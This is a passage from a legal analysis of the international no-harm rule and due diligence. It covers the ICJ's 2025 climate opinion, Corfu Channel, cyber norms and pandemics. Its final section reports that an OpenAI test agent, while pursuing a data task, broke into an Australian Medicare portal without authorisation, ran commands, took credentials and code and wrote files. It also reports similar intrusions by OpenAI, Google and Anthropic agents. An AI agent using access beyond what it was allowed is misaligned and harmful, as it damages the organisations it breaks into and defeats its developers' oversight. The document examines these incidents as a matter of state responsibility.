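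The Court also found that the no-harm rule covers cumulative harm. An activity that is trivial by itself may contribute to significant harm in combination with others. States must therefore assess the combined effects of their own and their companies' activities, even if each state's share of the responsibility is hard to identify (paragraph 276).

### How much care the rule demands

Due diligence usually varies with each state's circumstances, but for the climate the Court thought it could also set a general standard, which it called "stringent" (paragraph 138). Its reasons were that the risk was scientifically beyond dispute, threatened every state, and was urgent (paragraph 137). States therefore owe "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention". The duty is still one of conduct, which a state breaches only if it fails to take all the measures within its power (paragraph 409).

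The first of those reasons relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose experts review the research every few years. Government representatives go through the summaries of its reports line by line before publication, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings in court. A state that wanted the stringent standard applied to another danger would need comparable evidence or a different argument.

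Under the more general rule in paragraph 275, whether a risk is significant depends on the probability and severity of harm taken together, and the required care increases with both. The ILC defines risk in much the same way but expressly includes a low probability of disaster. The Court did not have to consider that kind of case because climate change was already causing harm.

The Court then listed the main elements of due diligence:

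| Element | What the Court expects | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate measures | Laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover public and private operators | 281–282 |
| Scientific knowledge | An active search for the information needed to judge the risk; new findings can raise the standard | 283–284 |
| Technology | Use of readily available means of prevention, with caution if they bring risks of their own | 286 |
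| International standards | Attention to current standards, including some that are not binding | 287–288 |
| Capability | More from states with greater means, and more from any state as it develops | 290–292 |
| Precaution | No delay merely because the science is uncertain | 293–294 |
| Risk assessment | A study of particularly significant projects, based on the best available science | 295–298 |
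| Notification and consultation | Talks with other states if these are necessary to decide on preventive measures | 299 |

The element of scientific knowledge means that a government cannot plead ignorance if it had the means to find out and did not try. A poor state that lacks those means may have an excuse.

Precaution matters most where experts disagree. The Court adopted a passage from the 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining, under which a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" (paragraph 294). New York lost the sewage case that the Trail award relied on because experts disagreed, but under the 2025 opinion such disagreement would not excuse a government that did nothing.

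The Court gave the precautionary principle a smaller role than some vulnerable states would have liked. It said that the principle "guides" states in determining what care they owe, and it cited the Rio Declaration's version, which refers to cost-effective measures. A government that investigated a plausible warning and adopted moderate safeguards might well comply. The Court did not generally require states to prove that their activities were safe.

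The opinion also helps answer whether a careless state breaks the central duty of prevention before any harm occurs, which the river judgments left open. The duty applies when there is a risk of significant harm, even if nobody has suffered harm yet (paragraph 274). A state that does not exercise due diligence "commits an internationally wrongful act" (paragraph 409). It can be responsible whether or not its act causes harm, because damage matters only when a victim seeks reparation (paragraph 433).

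Read together, these passages mean that a state breaches the rule by being careless, even if no harm results. They are the strongest authority so far for that view, but they do not settle it. The Court was discussing the climate system, which had already been harmed, and it did not explain how its statements fit with its 2015 river judgment, which rejected the substantive claims because harm had not been proven.

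### What the Court took from the law of the sea tribunal

Before the ICJ called the standard stringent, ITLOS, which interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, had done so in an advisory opinion of 21 May 2024. The Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law, founded by Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda in 2021, requested that opinion. Its founding treaty allows it to ask the tribunal for advice on the Convention. The commission did not need the support of a majority of the world's governments, but it could make the request only because the question concerned the sea.

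ITLOS first had to decide whether greenhouse gases pollute the sea. The Convention defines pollution as the introduction of substances or energy that damages the marine environment, and carbon dioxide fits because the oceans absorb both the gas and the heat it traps. States must therefore take "all necessary measures" against this pollution. In a summary of the opinion, ITLOS explained that an objective test, rather than each state's own judgment, determines which measures are necessary. The test takes account of the best available science and the standards in the climate treaties, including the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The tribunal called the required diligence stringent because of the high risk of serious harm.

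A year later the ICJ cited this opinion for the stringent standard, the formula that combines probability with severity, and the point about cumulative effects. It said that it should give "great weight" to the tribunal's reading of the Convention (paragraph 338). It also went further, using findings about a treaty to explain a rule of custom. The United States is not among the Convention's 170 parties, but custom binds it anyway. A critic could object that only the Convention's parties had agreed to a duty to take all necessary measures. The Court would presumably reply that it had its own reasons for a strict standard, which it set out in paragraph 137.

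The two opinions differ more on the consequences of a breach. EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* points out that ITLOS addressed what states must do but not the consequences if they fail. The General Assembly had expressly asked the ICJ about consequences, so the court had to address companies, causation and compensation.

### Governments and the companies they regulate

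Some participants argued that states cannot be responsible for emissions because private businesses produce most of them. The Court rejected this argument in paragraph 428, because due diligence includes a duty to regulate private actors, and a state that neglects this duty is responsible for its own omission. The ILC articles already supported this reasoning, but the Court had never applied it to a whole industry.

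The previous paragraph of the opinion gives examples of what may count as a failure, including producing fossil fuels, granting licences to explore for them and subsidising them. The Court added that the unlawful act is failing to protect the climate with proper care, not emitting greenhouse gases in itself. A state could therefore lawfully license a new gas field if it had assessed the effects and the project was compatible with its other duties, though after this opinion it would have to justify the decision more fully.

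### Many contributors and many victims

Large emitters also argued that nobody could prove which state had caused which damage. Some vulnerable states wanted the Court to presume causation. The Court found neither position convincing (paragraph 435) and kept its usual test, which requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury.

In a climate case, the test for causation has two stages (paragraph 437). A claimant must first show that climate change caused a particular event or trend, which scientists can often establish. It must then show how far the resulting damage is due to a particular state or group of states. The Court accepted that the causal link is more tenuous than for local pollution, but said it is not impossible to prove. The Court noted that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to past and present global emissions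 (paragraph 429).

Suppose, for example, that a cyclone does $200 million of damage to an island state, and that scientists attribute a quarter of the damage, $50 million, to climate change. The island sues a state that has produced 10 per cent of all emissions, so that state's share is $5 million. If proper care would have avoided half of those emissions, only half the share results from a breach. The island would then receive $2.5 million, or just over 1 per cent of its loss. The Court did not prescribe this method, and another court might divide the loss differently. But any method based on shares of emissions will produce small awards against each defendant.

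Each injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of every state whose wrongful acts damaged the climate (paragraph 431), so the island would not have to sue all the polluters at once. If the exact loss is uncertain, a court may in exceptional cases award a lump sum within the range that the evidence supports (paragraph 454). The ICJ did this in 2022, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo sought more than $11 billion from Uganda for war damage and the court awarded $325 million.

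The possibility of reparations received most of the publicity. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) reported in *ICJ*, an explainer for the website Carbon Brief, that countries harmed by climate change may be entitled to them. To obtain reparations, a claimant has to prove a breach, damage and the link between the two. Reparation can take forms other than money, such as rebuilding infrastructure or restoring ecosystems (paragraph 451).

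Other remedies do not depend on damage. A state in breach must end the breach, which could require it to repeal the laws or cancel the measures that constitute it (paragraph 447). An order to stop would be far more useful than a right to damages against a danger that might leave no survivors to compensate.

A state can bring such a claim even if it has not been injured. The Court held in paragraph 440 that duties to protect the climate, including the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, are owed to all states (*erga omnes*), because every state has an interest in protecting shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Switzerland, for example, could bring a claim over emissions that were flooding Tuvalu. It could demand that the polluter stop, promise not to repeat the breach and compensate Tuvalu, but it could not claim compensation for itself (paragraph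 443). It would still need a defendant that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

### Does the duty settle what a state must do?

The most serious criticism of the opinion is that it does not tell states how far to cut their emissions. In *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, Mayer accepts that the Court identified a customary duty binding every state, but finds it unclear what the duty requires and how a court could tell whether a state had complied. If two similar countries plan to cut their emissions by 40 and 55 per cent, for example, the requirement that a state use "all the means at its disposal" does not show whether the first country has broken the law.

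The climate treaties supply much of the detail that custom lacks. The Court held that national plans under the Paris Agreement must reflect a state's highest possible ambition and must together be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C (paragraph 270). For now, a state that fully complies with the climate treaties in good faith probably also mostly complies with custom (paragraph 314), so custom adds little for such a state. There is no treaty on the danger from AI and no equivalent of the IPCC, so a court would have much less from which to derive a precise standard.

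States that stay outside the climate treaties or leave them owe the same duties under customary international law as other states. If they do not cooperate in an equivalent way, they have "the full burden of demonstrating" that their policies comply with those duties (paragraph 315). This is the only place where the Court clearly moved the burden onto the state accused of neglect. It soon became relevant to the United States, whose withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026.

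Defenders of the opinion reply that general standards still have content. A post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog argues that the three international courts that advised on climate change, the ICJ, ITLOS and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, have made due diligence both objective and stringent. The ICJ similarly wrote that the elements of due diligence offer guidance and that their application is a matter for objective assessment (paragraph 300). National courts make comparable assessments when they decide whether a driver or a surgeon took reasonable care, without a statute that lists every careless act.

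This reply works for the clear cases. A state with no relevant law, no risk assessment and no inspectors would be in breach on any reading. It works less well for most governments, which fall between the extremes. Judges can assess a surgeon by the standards of the medical profession, but governments have no settled professional practice for cutting emissions. Mayer suggests that courts look at a set of indicators of whether a state has taken proper care. That seems a sensible way to make the duty usable, because a judge could identify warning signs without first calculating the correct level of effort for each country.

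Others have called the opinion weak because it names no state as responsible and leaves so much to later cases. That is harsh, since the General Assembly did not ask the Court to name one. A more precise answer would also have looked like legislation, and the states that most needed persuading would have found it easier to reject.

The Court was firmer about cooperation. States must make good-faith efforts to find appropriate forms of collective action, though they do not have to sign new treaties (paragraph 304). They may not present their contributions as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny (paragraph 306). The Court also wrote that the customary duties provide a standard for judging whether existing treaties are still adequate (paragraph 307). A government that refused even to discuss joint measures would therefore struggle to show due diligence.

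### What has happened since

Lawyers quickly began to use the opinion. ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law charity, published notes in February to help them cite it in current and future cases. Some courts have already cited it. *Obbligati ad agire* (2026), a short report in the Italian weekly Internazionale, gives the example of a Dutch ruling that the government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The ruling shows that the opinion can influence national judges. But Bonaire's residents are under Dutch rule and their case rested mainly on human rights, so the ruling is weak evidence of how one state would fare against another under the no-harm rule.

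In February 2026 Vanuatu returned to the General Assembly with a draft resolution on putting the opinion into effect (PINA, *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation*, 2026). The United States pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the text, according to Internazionale. On 20 May, after debating several amendments, the Assembly adopted a resolution backing the opinion. According to allAfrica (2026), 141 states voted for it and 28 abstained. The eight states that voted against it were Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen.

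The resolution has no immediate practical effect, but it strengthens the opinion by providing useful evidence of opinio juris. The judges had cited little state practice for extending the no-harm rule to the climate, and 141 governments have now endorsed their conclusions, even if some were voting for the cause more than for each legal proposition. According to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*, the resolution should encourage stronger action and give future litigants something to rely on.

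The United States might cite its vote to argue that it never accepted the wider rule. International law exempts a state that has persistently objected to a custom, but only if it objected while the custom was forming. The United States affirmed the basic duty at Stockholm in 1972, so it would have to argue that the duty to protect the climate is a separate rule, and the Court declined to treat it as one.

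Few, if any, large emitters seem to have changed their policies because of the opinion. The United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement six months before the Court issued the opinion and did not reverse that decision afterwards. At COP31, the UN climate conference of November 2026, Vanuatu was still insisting that the opinion must guide the talks (PINA, *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31*, 2026).

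## Whether the rule reaches beyond the environment: Corfu Channel, cyber operations and epidemics

The cases on fumes, sewage, fallout and greenhouse gases concern physical damage and mostly belong to environmental law. They do not settle whether a state must also prevent harm transmitted through software. Lawyers who think it must usually rely on the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which concerned mines in a sea channel.

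### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The British navy thought the channel was safe because minesweepers had cleared it in 1944 and checked it in 1945. One destroyer struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the other struck a second mine while towing her. The explosions killed 45 sailors and wounded 42, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Three weeks later the navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes and cut loose 22 mines.

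The Court never found out who had laid the mines. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the judges wanted firmer proof of such a serious charge. They still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to five, because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

Britain had no direct proof of that knowledge, and the Court refused to presume it just because the mines were in Albanian waters. But a state's exclusive control of its territory can prevent a victim from getting direct evidence, so the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on its waters, and one of its batteries had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. After the explosions it protested about the British fleet but not about the mines, and it opened no judicial inquiry. The channel was also easy to watch. The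 nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, the minelayers would have needed at least two hours, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that ordinary lookouts would have noticed the minelaying.

The judges also held unanimously that Britain's minesweeping had violated Albanian sovereignty, and they rejected Britain's plea of self-help. A state that suffers from another's neglect therefore may not simply enter the other state's territory to remove the danger.

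The Court based Albania's duty to warn on considerations of humanity, on the freedom of maritime communication, and on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that are "contrary to the rights of other States". The last of these does not mention ships, the environment or physical damage, so lawyers have quoted it in disputes about many other subjects. It has two limits:

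- **Knowledge.** The state must know of the activity or, on the more common reading, ought to know of it. Control of the territory does not prove this by itself.
- **Rights.** The activity must infringe a legal right of the other state. Harm alone is not enough.

The no-harm rule is wider than the Corfu principle because it also covers lawful activities and foreseeable risks. A government that lets a company train a dangerous model may expose other countries to a risk without letting anyone violate those countries' rights. The Corfu principle fits better once a system breaks into a foreign government's computers, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia in June 2026.

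The principle also carries less authority than its fame suggests. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), a paper drawing on a round table at the think tank Chatham House, points out that Albania had conceded the obligation in its pleadings. The judges therefore never heard an argument about how far it extends.

### "Should" or "must" in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. The wording is close to that of the Corfu judgment, but the experts wrote "should" and listed the norm as voluntary. In 2021 a second group, which included all five permanent members of the Security Council, explained that a state should take reasonable and feasible steps to deal with such an act if it knows of it or receives notice of it in good faith.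 That same year, a working group open to all UN members could not agree on any text about due diligence.

UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the norm's legal status among the main points on which states disagree. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence* collects government statements on it, and the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) gives EU members' joint view.

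| View of the duty in cyberspace | Governments, with the date of the statement |
|---|---|
| Binding | African Union (2024), European Union and its members (2024), Costa Rica (2023), Japan, Norway and Switzerland (2021) |
| Not shown to be binding | United States and United Kingdom (2021), Israel and Argentina (2020) |
| Undecided | Canada (2022), Singapore (2021), New Zealand (2020) |
| Ambiguous | China (2021) |

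Some of these statements are old. New Zealand, for example, published a newer position in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

The African Union and the EU together include 81 of the 193 UN members, so support for a binding duty is much broader than it was in 2021. But collective declarations may overstate what each member believes. At UN talks in July 2026, South Africa, an African Union member, still used "should", the wording of the voluntary norm, according to a transcript of the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). At the same meeting, Switzerland spoke for 33 states, most of which had already called the duty binding, and listed due diligence among the subjects that needed more discussion. More than 100 states have published positions on international law in cyberspace, according to the *EU Statement*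 (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, but that figure covers every legal topic and doesn't measure support for due diligence.

Support is weakest among the states that matter most for frontier AI. The United States, Britain and Israel do not accept that the duty binds them in cyberspace, and Canada is still studying the question. France accepts that it is bound. China's statement says that no state "shall" knowingly allow such use of its territory, which sounds like a legal obligation. But it protects "national security or interests", a broader and vaguer category than other states' rights, and China also joined the 2021 consensus on a voluntary norm. A state at risk could cite the statement to China but would be unwise to rely on it.

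### Why some governments resist

Britain argues that governments would not have called the norm non-binding if they already thought the law required it. Canada replies that agreement on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding rule on the same subject. Canada is right on this point, because states can restate an existing legal duty as a voluntary norm, but the 2015 text is still poor evidence of opinio juris.

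The American position is closer than it appears to that of states that accept a general obligation. The United States says it has not identified the state practice and opinio juris needed to establish one, but also that a state "must take reasonable steps" once another state has notified it of harmful activity. After criminal hackers shut down Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel network, in May 2021, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack. He said the hackers were in Russia and its authorities had "some responsibility to deal with this", but he did not accuse Russia of breaking international law.

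Whether the duty is legally binding still matters in practice. If it is, states harmed by a breach may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law permits as a proportionate response to another state's breach. France, Denmark and Switzerland say that neglect of due diligence can justify countermeasures. A government that doubts the duty exists would see countermeasures taken against it as unlawful. States with strong intelligence services have another reason to be cautious about a binding duty, since acting against every intruder they detect could reveal their detection methods.

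Israel objects that due diligence developed in environmental law, where a government can usually supervise the source of the harm, such as a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. That fairly describes hackers who route an attack through a dozen countries. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, similarly warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any one jurisdiction. But the objection is much weaker for frontier AI development, which a few known companies carry out in very large data centres that a government can find and inspect about as easily as a power plant.

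### What the binding version requires

Governments that accept the duty mostly describe it as a duty to stop harmful operations rather than prevent them. The EU declaration applies once a state knows or ought to have known of an operation, and it says that states need not monitor all activity on their networks as a precaution. As an example of what a state ought to know, Norway says it should more readily notice well-known malicious software than a sophisticated new kind. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of cyber law, treats the duty as binding but also excludes prevention from it.

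Ireland goes further, holding that a state must take reasonable preventive measures if it is aware of an identifiable risk that people in its jurisdiction intend to carry out harmful cyber activities. Even this duty would not easily cover an accident at an AI company, because the company does not intend to attack anyone. The river cases, by contrast, require a state to assess a risky project before it starts. So even if every government accepted due diligence in cyberspace, a state exposed to frontier AI would gain only part of what it wants.

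The cyber debate is more helpful to such a state on which kinds of harm count. The ILC limited its articles on prevention to physical consequences, but according to the CCDCOE guide, the Tallinn experts agreed that a cyber operation can cause transboundary harm without injuring anyone or damaging any object. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic take the same view of the harm that triggers due diligence, and the Czech government gives serious interference with critical infrastructure as an example.

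Of the more than 25 governments that called due diligence binding, *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* found only two, Costa Rica and Norway, that relied on the no-harm rule itself. Norway says the duty applies to any hazardous activity that creates a risk of transboundary harm. Costa Rica says it covers non-physical harm, even from lawful activities, and gives disinformation as an example. These statements come closest to what a claim about AI would need, but two governments are too few to establish a general practice, and neither hosts a leading AI developer.

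### The Oxford Process

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of international lawyers started the Oxford Process, a project to draft statements of the law that governments could not agree on themselves. Harold Koh, a co-founder and former legal adviser to the US State Department, said at Harvard Law School that official efforts had stalled. More than 100 lawyers signed each statement.

The first, in May 2020, covered attacks on health care and declared that a state must take all feasible measures against a cyber operation from its territory if it is or should be aware that the operation will harm health-care facilities abroad. Later statements dealt with vaccine research, elections, information operations and ransomware. The one on information operations, the Oxford Process' *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, is more cautious about harm abroad. It contains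 no general duty to prevent such harm, only separate rules such as the ban on propaganda for war and a state's duty to protect the human rights of people within its jurisdiction.

The signatories cannot make law, but they have influenced governments' stated positions on it. Costa Rica cites the ransomware statement in its national position, and the Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* cites the one on health care. Koh says the group also plans to address AI. A similar statement on frontier AI could give exposed states some agreed language before any treaty exists. However, the United States and Britain have not changed their view of due diligence in response to the earlier statements.

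### Can lawyers infer a general duty?

In *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, Coco and de Souza Dias, two scholars connected with the Oxford work, try to avoid the question of whether a special rule for cyberspace exists. They argue that a "patchwork" of older duties already applies online unless states have agreed otherwise. These duties are the Corfu principle, the no-harm rule, the duty to protect human rights and certain duties in armed conflict.

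Kenny (2023) replies that supporters of the first two patches assume what they need to prove. In his view, due diligence is a standard of care that has to attach to a particular rule, and states created those rules separately for areas such as rivers, diplomats and genocide. In the Corfu case, the rule was the right of innocent passage through the strait. He also cites the ICJ's 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, in which the court warned against treating the duty to prevent genocide as a model for other duties of prevention.

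His most useful example is banking. A government that regulates its banks badly can set off a financial crisis around the world, yet it is subject only to non-binding standards of care. That could hardly be the case if carelessness and serious harm abroad were enough for a breach. The example is a convincing argument against an unlimited no-harm rule but not against the Corfu principle, because a bank failure does not normally violate another state's rights.

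Kenny's reading of the two judgments is less convincing. In 1949 the Court listed the general obligation separately from the freedom of maritime communication, which it would have had no reason to do if the obligation were only about navigation. In 2007 the Court said that its decision did not "purport to find whether" a general duty of prevention existed, which leaves the matter open. Kenny also wrote before the African Union and EU declarations of 2024, so the evidence of opinio juris is now stronger. His best point is still about state practice, since he found no reported case in which a state had acted against a cyber operation because it believed that a legal duty of due diligence required it to.

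### Epidemics

Miller extends the general view well beyond hacking. He argues that the Trail Smelter principle is fundamentally about a state's failure to regulate what happens on its territory, and that it could therefore cover COVID-19 if regulatory failure in China caused the pandemic. He does not try to determine whether China was at fault. His article grew out of testimony he gave to a US Senate committee in 2020.

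A state that adopted Miller's argument would need clear and convincing evidence that acts or omissions in China caused harm of serious consequence on its territory. The harm would be easy to show. Miller cites over 600 million confirmed infections and perhaps 20 million deaths, and he counts damage to health and the economy as well as to the environment. He would reduce the remedy if the claimant's own poor response had worsened its losses.

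Proving the cause would be much harder. A World Health Organization (WHO) expert group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence on COVID-19 favoured a natural spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the requested information. A claimant could cite the Corfu judgment, which allows circumstantial evidence where the other state controls the proof, but the facts in that 1949 case led to a single conclusion, unlike the evidence here.

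The legal basis also depends on what went wrong. An escape from a laboratory would fit the ILC articles fairly well, since it would be a physical consequence of a hazardous activity and the articles cover harm to people. If the infection happened at a market, it is harder to identify a hazardous activity that the state should have licensed. If the fault was a late warning, the claimant could rely on the International Health Regulations without needing a general rule. This treaty binds China and requires a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency.

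No government brought a claim of this kind against China. China does not accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, and Miller adds that states may prefer to fight a disease without assigning blame. Governments were probably also reluctant because many had handled the virus badly themselves, and any of them might be the source of the next outbreak. The risk of trade retaliation probably discouraged them too. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods.

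Missouri, a US state and not a sovereign one, came closest to a successful claim. In 2025 a US federal court awarded it about $24 billion against China, which had not appeared in the case. The judgment was under American law and concerned the hoarding of protective equipment, not the outbreak, so it is of little help in interpreting the no-harm rule. As after Chernobyl, governments preferred new rules to lawsuits. In May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement on prevention and preparedness, which does not require the country where an outbreak begins to compensate others for their losses.

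### What turns on the choice

The two positions differ mainly over who has to prove what. If there is one general rule, it covers a new danger from the start, and a state claiming an exception has to prove it. If there are only specific rules, the state at risk has to show that governments have accepted a duty for that kind of harm. This could take a long time. For the environmental rule, 55 years passed between the final Trail award and the ICJ's first clear statement that the rule was law.

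| Kind of harm | With one general rule | With specific rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, such as ransomware from a private gang | The host state must act once it knows or should know | A voluntary norm, unless a treaty or other rule covers the operation |
| Economic, such as a banking collapse | A duty of care might follow, though the ILC excluded such harm from its articles | Non-binding standards |
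| Biological, such as a virus that escapes from a laboratory | The state must supervise the laboratory properly and warn others | Duties under health treaties, and under the ILC articles so far as they are custom |

The evidence best supports a position between the two. The Corfu principle seems to be general, but it does not cover every harmful policy, because it applies only when a state knowingly allows its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. There is good support for applying the no-harm rule to physical dangers, including those to human health, but very little so far for applying it to purely digital or economic harm.

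Some dangers from AI span more than one row of the table. For example, if a model helped someone make a pathogen, the harm would have a digital source, but people would die from disease.

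## The OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government system

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing entered an Australian government server without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by browsing websites, without a person approving each one. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, writes that this is thought to be the first time an agent has hacked into a government system by itself. Governments have mostly debated cross-border digital harm with human hackers in mind. The developer was American, the server was Australian and nobody had ordered the intrusion, so the incident raises, on a very small scale, most of the questions that a claim under the no-harm rule would.

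### What the agent did

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. The model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding them and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance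 scheme.

OpenAI says the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, examined source code and wrote files. The company found no sign that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that the evidence showed no broader compromise of the agency's network. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the system had not been compromised in any way. That second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the model ran commands and wrote files.

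OpenAI's delay in discovering and reporting the intrusion angered the Australian government more than the loss of data did. According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
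| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion while reviewing old test runs |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Marles and apparently does not mention it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system and tells the national cyber security centre |
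| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 22 September | OpenAI and Australian officials hold their first technical discussion |
| 23 September | Albanese announces the incident in New York (24 September in Australia) |

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and named three other bodies whose websites its models had accessed: Victoria's health department, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the crime bureau heard from OpenAI only on 18 September and the institute only on 24 September, after the prime minister's announcement. These cases are less clear because what the agents downloaded from the institute appears to have been public already, and OpenAI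 was unsure how much of the Victorian information should have been public.

### Hugging Face and other intrusions

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI then began reviewing its earlier tests for more victims and found the Medicare intrusion. According to Open Forum's *Running amok*, Hugging Face at first suspected a deliberate attack by another frontier laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so its case is a weaker example of transboundary harm than the Australian one.

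The review kept finding more incidents. By 6 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data. Hashim reports that Google's models also hacked other companies in May, and that Google discovered this in July but did not disclose it until the *Wall Street Journal* published the story in September. Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems too, but the company told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

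### Was there significant transboundary harm?

The effect crossed a border, since an American company's test changed files on an Australian agency's server. Even if OpenAI ran the model on rented machines in a third country, the United States would have jurisdiction over the company because of its nationality.

The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. The ILC's articles on prevention cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences, and the ICJ has stated the no-harm rule as a duty about the environment. Neither fits an AI agent reading and writing files. To make a claim, Australia would have to adopt Costa Rica and Norway's wider view that the no-harm rule covers digital harm, or rely on the Corfu Channel principle on acts that violate other states' rights.

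The harm must also be significant, which for the ILC means more than detectable. The statistics were not sensitive. The loss of source code and credentials was more serious, because an intruder could use them for a second attack, but there is no sign that anyone did. Most of the harm was probably the work created for officials, who had to find out what had happened, secure the system and call in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Stone asked people in government how much staff time this had taken, but nobody could tell him.

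Older cases differ on whether a state can recover such costs. The Trail Smelter tribunal refused to compensate the United States for its investigations. Canada recovered part of what it spent searching for the debris of Cosmos 954, but it had a treaty to invoke. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would require "serious adverse consequences" before a state's duty of due diligence applied. The Medicare intrusion almost certainly falls short of that standard, and probably of the ILC's lower one too.

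Australia could argue that the harm from all the incidents should be counted together. The ICJ applied the no-harm rule to cumulative harm in its 2025 climate opinion, and a single company had warned more than 100 organisations. But greenhouse gases combine to cause one global problem, while these intrusions affected separate victims in separate ways. A court might reasonably decide that a hundred small harms to different organisations do not amount to significant harm to any one state.

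### What the United States knew and required

OpenAI is a private company, so its conduct is not attributable to the United States. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, by the former White House official Cory Alpert, notes that nobody has suggested the US government ordered the intrusion. A claim against the United States would therefore depend heavily on what its government knew or should have known.

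Albania must have known about the mines in the Corfu Channel, but there is no public evidence that the American government knew of the Medicare intrusion before OpenAI told Australia. There is also little to show that it should have foreseen the intrusion in June, a month before the breach of Hugging Face. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before that breach, that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. But a warning inside a company does not put its government on notice. According to the *Washington Post*, OpenAI's agents also probed American federal agencies, which makes it harder to believe that officials knew about the problem and tolerated it.

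Claims about later incidents would be stronger than an Australian claim about June, because after July the American government could hardly call such behaviour unforeseeable. Hashim reports that the research organisation Transluce found signs that OpenAI's agents had been trying to break into websites as early as 6 March and as recently as 16 September. An organisation that suffered an intrusion in September could ask what American officials had done since July.

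American law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, including many computers abroad. But Congress had passed no law specifically requiring developers to contain their models during training or to warn foreign victims. The United States could also cite the laws of individual states in its defence, because international law treats a federation as a single state. If these were inadequate too, Australia could rely on the *Alabama* arbitration, which rejected weak domestic law as an excuse. The United States would answer that governments need some time to legislate for a new danger, which is reasonable for June 2026 but becomes less convincing with each new incident.

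Australia's past statements would not help it much. In 2017 it wrote that a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows about the act and can stop it. The word "should" leaves doubt about whether this is a legal duty, and the statement is about stopping a known operation rather than preventing an accident at a company.

### The duty to warn

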